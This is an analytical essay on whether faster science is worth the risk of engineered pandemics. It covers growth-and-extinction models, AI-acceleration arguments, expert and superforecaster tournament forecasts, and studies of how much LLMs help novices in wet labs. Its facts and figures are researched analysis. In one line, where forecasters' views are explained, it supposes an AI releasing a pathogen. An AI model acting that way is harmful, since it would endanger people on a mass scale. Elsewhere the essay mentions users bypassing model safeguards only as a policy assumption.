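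The forecasts also imply that the danger eventually recedes. The experts expect the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people to rise to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The superforecasters expect it to fall only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Clancy removed the effect of transformative AI from these numbers, but nobody knows how much of the remaining decline the forecasters attributed to science.

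### Speed along a path of technologies

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who writes about AI, put the argument for speed in its most general form. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the yearly risk of catastrophe δ depend on the level of technology *A*. They call this *state risk*, because it comes from being in a dangerous state. The total risk over all time is

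X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through level *A*. The chance that civilisation survives is e^(−X). Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at every level and so halves *X*. If *X* is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary speed-up does no harm. Stopping at any level with some risk makes catastrophe certain in the end. Sending the world back to 1924, in their example, might lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

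The result holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample where it does not. In it, the yearly risk is the level of technology, *A*, multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², because safety improves with time t however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Clancy's baseline similarly assumes that AI or some other upheaval ends the perils on a schedule that science does not affect.

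Developing a technology may itself create risk, such as a laboratory experiment going wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk* and model the yearly risk as proportional to the speed of technological progress, Ȧ, raised to a power ζ. At ζ = 1, each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way, so faster science changes when the risk occurs but not its total. Above 1, each experiment is more dangerous when more are under way, perhaps because regulators can check only so many at once, so faster science raises the total risk.

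Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, adds that transition risk can limit that rate, but that the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a strong argument against stopping technology permanently, but weaker support for a metascience grant, because a funder needs to know whether today's pace is already above the safest one.

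### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Faster science helps only if it leads to a safer future, and the growth models give a reason why it might. As people get richer, another television matters less to them and another year of life matters more. Economists describe this with a curvature parameter, γ. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, as in Clancy's model, and rises without limit as consumption grows. Above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and even unlimited consumption brings only a finite gain.

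The economist Charles Jones built *Life and Growth* (2016) on this idea. The central quantity, which Jones uses again in later work, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u(c) is the utility of consuming *c* and u′(c) is the utility of a little more. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, from a life-year worth $250,000 and consumption of about $40,000 a person. If consumption doubled, *v* would rise to 6.7 at γ = 1, to 13 at γ = 2 and to 25.5 at γ = 3.

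With enough curvature, the best policy in the 2016 model moves researchers from ordinary inventions to life-saving ones, which slows growth in consumption. Clancy points out that growth in this model competes with safety for researchers but does no harm itself. The data fit the prediction fairly well: medicine has taken a rising share of American research and spending, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this money protects people from familiar dangers, so the spending is weak evidence that they will pay to prevent an unprecedented one.

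Moving researchers towards safety also requires knowing which technologies are safe. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models a choice between two technologies whose harms become known only through use. Spreading research across both is not always best, because more work on the leading technology can make it worth using even if it proves harmful. Making developers liable for damage often works better than restricting them in advance. But Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from one step of progress, and liability offers no protection against a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to sue.

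Aschenbrenner applied Jones's mechanism to extinction. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, found that risk would rise and then fall as a society grew richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The exception was a world in which risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields little, where catastrophe might be unavoidable. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a planner choose the share *x* of potential output that people consume, giving up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

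δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast technology raises the risk, and β, which is larger, sets how fast sacrifice lowers it. At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the risk rises with technology. Later the planner gives up a growing share of output and the risk declines. It declines fast enough to leave any chance of permanent survival only if γ is above 1.

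In their simulation, with γ at 1.5, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving for good, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, risk falls by only about 0.4% a year, so the gain comes mostly from skipping ten dangerous years.

Objections to these models mostly concern the planner. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the original model tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers come from technology. The 2024 version answers him by putting technology directly into the equation for risk, but it still assumes a planner who chooses the best safety policy for the whole world. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the first draft, replied that fear of conquest can drive countries to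 build dangerous weapons however rich they are. A result summarised in *LLMs and the importance of verification* (2026) supports this: in a model of competitors racing, the amount of harm a global catastrophe would do doesn't affect how they act. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the safety spending may never come if people set an AI's values before they recognise the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme policy failures can reverse their result. For engineered pandemics, the failure need not be extreme in every country, because a virus released where safety is poor would spread to countries where safety is good.

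### How much extinction risk growth can justify

*The A.I. Dilemma*, which Jones (2024) published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, considers a technology that raises growth to 10% a year but adds a yearly extinction risk δ. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g / δ

where *g* is the growth rate. With δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so people should carry on until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 it takes 4.5 years and a 4% chance. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, already below today's 6, and society should stop at once whatever the curvature.

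A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble and calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the utility function is more curved, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both mean more years of life. Placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, placing more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk, to above 90% in one of Jones's examples. That example holds birth rates constant, so longer lives permanently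 increase population growth.

Clancy's choice of logarithmic utility favours faster science. Incomes in the model roughly double over the 74 years before a discovery's benefits typically arrive. With a more curved utility function (γ = 2), the same percentage rise in income would be worth only about half as much by then. Income accounts for 39 of the 69 points of return in the realistic model without perils, so more curvature would lower the return noticeably. The health gains depend much less on this choice.

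Jones has since asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk from AI. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, reports the results in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing, and the main version that counts only people now alive justifies over 8%. These figures are high because a life is usually valued at about $10 million in the United States, which makes removing a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 a person. The right amount to spend still depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

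In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts only people alive today and reaches a much bolder conclusion. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might have 1,400, so launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When he assumes that waiting makes the launch safer, he mostly finds that the best delay is a few years or none, except where the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

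In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom notes in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk for its own sake. The 97% figure therefore excludes the loss of every later generation, which determines the result in Clancy's extinction model.

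## What experts and superforecasters predicted, and how their forecasts have scored

Clancy's risk figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war and climate change. Clancy calls the results the gold standard for estimating future biological risk and puts the burden on critics to justify using anything else. The institute has since scored forecasts on the first questions to resolve and surveyed new groups about biological risk, so there is now some evidence on whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts.

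### How the tournament worked

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other. In the fourth stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and arguments.

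It is hard to pay people for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100. The economist Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained its solution in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the institute set aside money for bonuses and used a scoring rule under which people expect to earn the most by giving their honest probability. For the long-run questions, it also asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded accurate predictions. The institute had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public with short-run questions. People who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people whose pay depended on the truth, and both groups did better than people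 with no incentive. However, the extinction figures that most people quote are the participants' own stated beliefs, which the institute did not reward.

Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two doctors and a professor. The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating this group as typical of the field. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Karger suspects, however, that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part.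 Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time.

### The forecasts for engineered pandemics

The table gives each group's median forecast, with half the group's forecasts above it and half below. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
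| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

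The two groups disagree more as the outcome gets worse. The experts' median forecast for 2100 is about two and a half times the superforecasters' for an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people, about four times for one that kills over 10%, and a hundred times for one that causes extinction. The experts' medians imply that about one in three engineered pandemics that kill over 10% of people would go on to cause extinction, compared with about one in eighty for the superforecasters' medians.

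The experts' answers also fit together poorly. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by governments and for attacks by others, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19 in total. Yet the experts gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2050. Accidents could explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts were thinking of a scenario the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

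The extinction figures are the least reliable in the table, and they matter most for the decision about science. The organisers feared that a debate about how a pathogen could end humanity might produce dangerous ideas, so they kept those questions out of the main tournament and asked them only in surveys before and after it, where nobody had to write down reasons. Only seven biosecurity experts answered the second survey, and the 1% is their median. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.1% in the first survey to 0.01% in the second, and Williams found that the fall was not due to people dropping out. If Clancy had used the superforecasters' earlier answer, the two groups' estimates would have differed by a factor of about 14 instead of 143.

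### From a forecast for 2100 to a yearly risk

Clancy's model uses the annual risk during the time of perils, assuming the present epistemic regime lasts. A low forecast for 2100 does not give this risk directly, because it could mean either that deadly viruses are hard to make or that the forecaster expects AI to have transformed the world before anyone makes one.

Clancy separated these possibilities by working out how likely each group thought the regime was to end by 2100. The superforecasters' answers imply 3.65%, the sum of a 0.9% chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pathogens and a 2.75% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year. The experts' answers imply 30.1%, with 5.1% for extinction and 25% for growth. Clancy assumes that no engineered pandemic can happen after the regime ends, so he divides each group's forecast by the chance that the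 regime lasts. This raises the experts' 1% to 1.43% and hardly changes the superforecasters' 0.01%. Spread over the 62 or 63 years between the start of the perils and 2100, the results give a yearly extinction risk of 0.02286% for the experts and 0.00016% for the superforecasters.

This explains how different expectations about AI turned a hundredfold disagreement in the survey into a 143-fold one in the model. The model also combines forecasts from different groups. The 25% is the AI specialists' forecast, while the total extinction risk behind the 5.1% is the median of experts on all subjects. Clancy acknowledges the mismatch but expects it to matter little, since experts' views on different catastrophes were strongly correlated.

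The death rates need one more assumption, because forecasters in the tournament estimated only the chance that a pandemic would kill more than a given share of people. Clancy assumes that pandemics killing 1–10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%. When the perils begin, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people rises from 0.04% to 0.08% on the superforecasters' figures, and from 0.18% to 0.58% on the experts'. The extra yearly chance of dying is then 0.0021% for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts, an 18-fold difference. About three-fifths of the experts' figure comes from the risk of extinction. If extinction is left out of both figures, the difference falls to about eightfold.

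### Why neither side persuaded the other

The organisers offered cash prizes for persuasive arguments, with teammates voting on the winners, and hoped that the experts and superforecasters would move closer together, but they mostly did not. The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, which left the experts' figure about eight times as high. The gap widened on engineered pathogens.

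Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong, than if they weigh evidence impartially. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

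Some participants blamed the format. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, then waiting so long for replies that the details were no longer fresh. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant suspected that team loyalty made both sides stubborn. Among experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger recalled that some exchanges stalled because an expert would cite Toby Ord's published estimates and a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion.

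More time and better organised discussion did not bring forecasters much closer together either. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people work together to find what divided them over AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and understood each other's arguments well by the end, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Yet they expected that learning the answer to even the most informative question resolving by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts of a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, which means that much of the dispute was about when the danger would come.

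### How the short-term forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the third percentile in the tournament.

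However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

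The clearest differences were on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
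| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

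### The case for trusting the superforecasters

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts wrong. One reason is that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task gave a 0.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried.

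A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone who believes the risk is 30% and expects others to agree will miss a group median of 1% by 29 percentage points. Someone who believes it is 0.01% and makes the same mistake will miss by less than one point. If misses are measured in percentage points, people with low estimates can score well without understanding what others think. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which fits either explanation. The 2025 scoring is a more direct test because it compares forecasts with events. The Forecasting Research Institute found that all the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were close to zero.

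Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or another natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with such disasters, so the gap seems to reflect a pessimistic temperament. Clancy thinks it more likely that pessimists choose to study catastrophes than that optimists choose to enter forecasting tournaments, where they would learn from outcomes if they were too optimistic.

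But this comparison sorts people by their worry about AI, not by whether they are experts. The experts were not uniformly more pessimistic than the superforecasters. When Karger compared the two groups on extinction from natural disasters such as asteroids, where there is a long record to work from, both put the risk at about 0.004%. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the biosecurity experts about a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, and when the experts erred on climate technology, they were too optimistic.

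The scoring also suggests how superforecasters could underestimate danger. They earned their reputations on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. If predicting no change does well on such questions, as it did in the tournament, the winners will tend to be people who lean towards predicting no change. They would be right in most years but badly wrong when something new arrives, as superforecasters were about AI. Feedback would then strengthen the habit rather than correct it, as Clancy expects it to.

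The remaining argument is about track records, which Clancy admits are thin. In a 2023 dissertation, the economist David Rhys Bernard asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters' ranges contained the answer more often. An older study led by Gary Ackerman had futurists and biosecurity experts estimate the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their lowest estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, their midpoints to 2.75 and their highest to 5.4, and apparently one attack happened.

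Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the low end of the experts' range, which is about where the superforecasters' median falls. The reason is weak, because even if the correct expected number of attacks had been 2.75 and the attacks were independent, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing one or none. Ackerman's study also included no superforecasters and did not cover pandemics large enough to end civilisation.

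The later results have weakened each of the arguments for odds of three to one, but they do not show that the experts are right. Seven people whom the institute found partly through the existential-risk community are a poor basis for a figure of 1%, and on most questions the superforecasters have been just as accurate. The gap between the two extinction figures is still unexplained. Clancy prefers the superforecasters partly because they had heard the experts' arguments first, but the teams never debated the extinction questions, so that reason does not apply there. Karger advised Rodriguez and Harris not to choose a side, and said that if a conclusion depends on which group one believes, one should be less certain of it.

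### New forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys cover smaller disasters that could happen sooner. For its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

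The generalists gave similar answers, so the wide gap between the two groups in 2022 did not reappear. The tournament's experts also look unusually worried compared with the new figures. Their forecasts implied a 0.18% chance each year up to 2030 that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. If both they and the new panel were right, about 60% of human-caused epidemics that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million.

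Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. If so, the experts' answers, taken literally, imply a risk of about 1.5% a year.

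They also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. If AI let half of non-experts make a live virus, their median forecast of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

In a laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 of them eight weeks to attempt basic tasks in molecular biology. Some could use only the internet, and the rest could also use mid-2025 AI models, in some cases with the biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares their forecasts with the results.

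| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the closest and the virologists' were the furthest off, which supports the view that general forecasting skill can beat knowledge of the subject. The evidence is limited, because the differences between these forecasting groups were not statistically significant. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one trial group and four in the other, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The result also fits the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change, which helped them on the laboratory trial and hurt them on AI benchmarks.

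After learning the results of Active Site's trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their views moved closer together. The middle half of the initial forecasts had ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would put the risk at 0.7%. But they expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has progressed faster on benchmarks than most such forecasts predicted.

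This panel began its work after o3 had matched the virologists, and it counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. Its median was still 0.3%, although the earlier study suggested a figure closer to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and the later one may have assumed better safeguards. But the written test was probably a poorer sign of danger than the first panel thought, since a model could pass it while its users still struggled in the lab. Forecasts of how much risk an AI capability would bring therefore need checking once AI has that capability.

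### Why tiny probabilities are unstable

People in the tournament and its surveys had to choose between probabilities like 1% and 0.01%, which few people have practice doing. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public its extinction questions. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

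The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the original answer. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The lower figure is not necessarily the better one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. A percentage scale pushes estimates up, because 1% feels like a small answer. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human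 extinction at around 15%.

Comparison with known risks can also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The answer is about 1 in 50,000. Unlike guesses about stings, estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked against comparable statistics.

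The Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat the experiment with superforecasters or experts. In a comment on the institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, since the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with odds. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be very large. That is correct, and even a tenfold effect would matter here, because it would change Clancy's break-even value of the future about tenfold.

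Waiting to see which group is right would take too long to be useful. Each year of the perils without extinction would slightly favour the superforecasters' estimate of yearly risk over the experts', but it would take about 3,000 such years to double the odds in the superforecasters' favour. For pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity, which both groups think are much more likely, it would take about 140 years without one. Forecasters usually gain skill by being wrong often enough to learn, and these events are too rare for that.

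Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has a further objection to using forecasting tournaments for extreme risks. In 2013 he wrote a paper with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, on the difference between predicting whether something will happen and being exposed to its consequences. A tournament question about whether a pandemic will kill more than 1% of people is scored the same way whether 2% or 90% die, even though the second outcome is far worse for the people exposed. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022), Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued that a single best guess is of little use for quantities like pandemic deaths, where a few extreme cases can outweigh all the rest, and that skill at yes-or-no questions is no guide to the extremes.

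Clancy's calculation assumes an average death toll of 20% for large pandemics, because the tournament had no question about it. Doubling that figure to 40% would raise the extra death rate calculated from the superforecasters' answers by about 60%, even though the answers themselves would be the same.

Tetlock and two colleagues replied to Taleb in *False dichotomy alert*. They said the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that would resolve quickly, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. In their view, their aim of catching real threats without raising many false alarms complements Taleb's, which is to avoid missing a disaster even if that means many false alarms. They also argued that Taleb cannot avoid probabilities, since anyone who decides how much to pay for protection against a disaster is implicitly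 judging how likely it is. But they conceded that it is unclear how much their methods can improve judgements about rare events with enormous consequences.

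## Combining the forecasts and scenarios into one verdict

A funder has to approve or refuse the grants before anyone learns whether the superforecasters or the experts are closer to the truth. Clancy deals with this by dividing the possibilities into branches. The experts get a 25% chance of being right. If they are right, there is an even chance that attackers need no further discoveries in biology, in which case a pause comes too late to help. If it is not too late, there is another even chance that faster science would hurry the world through the danger to safety. In the remaining branch the danger is high and faster science only brings it closer. Its probability is

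25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

Clancy rounds this to 6%, calls that level of precision "a bit of a fiction", and concludes that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good for us.

So faster science is probably good, but it may still not be good in expectation. Clancy notes that large enough losses in the 6% of worlds could outweigh the gains in the other 94%. He doesn't take the calculation further because he is reluctant to trust a model so far from historical experience.

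### Finishing the sum

Clancy's results include every input to the sum except the value of the future. The calculation below uses Clancy's probabilities and the realistic health model, but Clancy does not give or endorse the total. The calculation assumes that a year of science adds no extinction risk if it is already too late or if science leads to safety.

| Scenario | Probability | Gain (world-years) | Added extinction risk | Probability × gain | Probability × risk |
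|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters are right | 75% | 0.030 | 0.00016% | 0.0225 | 0.00012% |
| Experts are right, but it is too late | 12.5% | 0.021 | 0 | 0.0026 | 0 |
| Experts are right, and science leads to safety | 6.25% | 0.021 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| Experts are right, and science only hastens the danger | 6.25% | 0.021 | 0.02286% | 0.0013 | 0.00143% |
| All scenarios | 100% | | | 0.0278 | 0.00155% |

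Faster science breaks even if the future is worth about 1,800 world-years, which is the expected gain divided by the expected risk. If the future is worth 1,000 world-years, a year of science does as much good as giving everyone alive four or five extra days of life. If the future is worth 10,000, it does as much harm as taking about 46 days of life from everyone. Faster science is 94% likely to be good in both cases.

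The last scenario accounts for about nine-tenths of the expected extinction risk. The superforecasters' scenario is twelve times as likely but accounts for less than a tenth, because its extinction risk is 143 times lower. The overall estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a scenario that Clancy estimated by multiplying three rough judgements.

The gains and losses are about equal at Davidson's 0.2% discount rate, which makes the future worth about 1,750 world-years. At the American government's 1.1% rate, the gains from faster science easily exceed the losses. Someone who expects civilisation to last tens of thousands of years and gives future lives full weight should refuse the grants, even if they agree with Clancy on every probability in the tree.

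The table slightly understates the case for science. In the branch where it is too late, a year of science causes no extra deaths, so the gain there should be about 0.03 instead of 0.021. Correcting this raises the break-even by about 4%, much less than changing the tree does.

### How much depends on the tree

The 6% probability that faster science is a mistake applies only if the future is worth between 95 and about 19,000 world-years. Below that range, faster science is worth the risk in every branch. Above it, faster science is not worth the risk in the superforecasters' worlds either, and the probability that it is a mistake rises to 81%. Clancy's statement that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good is therefore true only for people who value the future at less than about 19,000 world-years. Clancy considers the superforecasters' risks too remote to drive decisions, but that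 judgement about small probabilities does not follow from the model.

Clancy also halves the danger twice, but only in the experts' worlds. This is odd, because it could be too late in either kind of world, and science could lead to safety in either. Treating them alike makes little difference because the superforecasters' risk contributes so little, and other changes matter more.

| Change to the calculation | Break-even worth of the future (world-years) |
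|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| Both halvings in the superforecasters' worlds too | 1,900 |
| No halvings | just under 500 |
| 10% chance that the experts are right | 4,100 |
| 50% chance that the experts are right | 870 |
| Simple health model | 8,800 |

Multiplying the two halves also assumes they are independent. Two events with a 50% chance each can happen together anywhere from never to half the time, so the bad branch's probability could be anywhere from zero to 12.5%. The break-even would then range from about 23,000 to 930 world-years. Clancy considers the questions largely separate, but there are reasons to expect some connection. If attackers still need deep new biology, the same biology might also produce good vaccines, which would make the bad branch less likely. But the experts might be right because attack is much easier than defence, in which case science is less likely to lead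 to safety.

Clancy tried to build a pessimistic case from roughly the 90th percentile of the experts' forecasts. In this case, the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity is 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. The implied yearly risk is about 0.75% before 2030, then falls to 0.34% before rising again to 0.64%. This drop would be strange if the danger depended on future science. Clancy suggests that it fits better with a world already in the time of perils. If so, the more pessimistic the experts one believes, the more likely it is that a pause would come too late.

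The calculation also gives the future the same value in every branch. A world in which small groups can make viruses that end civilisation may stay dangerous for a long time, even after the present regime ends, which would make its future worth less. This bad branch accounts for nine-tenths of the loss from extinction, so the value of its future matters most. If that future were worth half as much as the future in the other branches, the break-even value for the others would rise to about 3,300 world-years.

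The assumption that matters most is the zero for worlds where science leads to safety. It is correct for a single extra year of science, but not for a permanent speed-up. In the earlier example of a danger running from year 10 to year 30, a permanent 10% speed-up shortens the danger by 1.8 years if science ends it and lengthens it by 0.9 years if something else does. Clancy gives those two cases equal probability, so the reduction outweighs the increase. The expected chance of extinction still falls by about 0.0012 percentage points after adding the superforecasters' worlds, where the danger also lasts longer.

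In that case there is no break-even, and faster science looks better the more the future is worth. This result relies on invented dates and on people deploying defences as fast as scientists discover them. Still, it means that a branch with a 6% probability can decide the answer in either direction. The same tree can count against a one-off gain and in favour of a lasting reform, which is what metascience funders usually hope for.

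### Two ways to pool a probability

Clancy's tree keeps the two forecasts apart until the end. Many analysts instead merge forecasts into a single probability first and then use that number in the decision. There are two standard ways to do it. A *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

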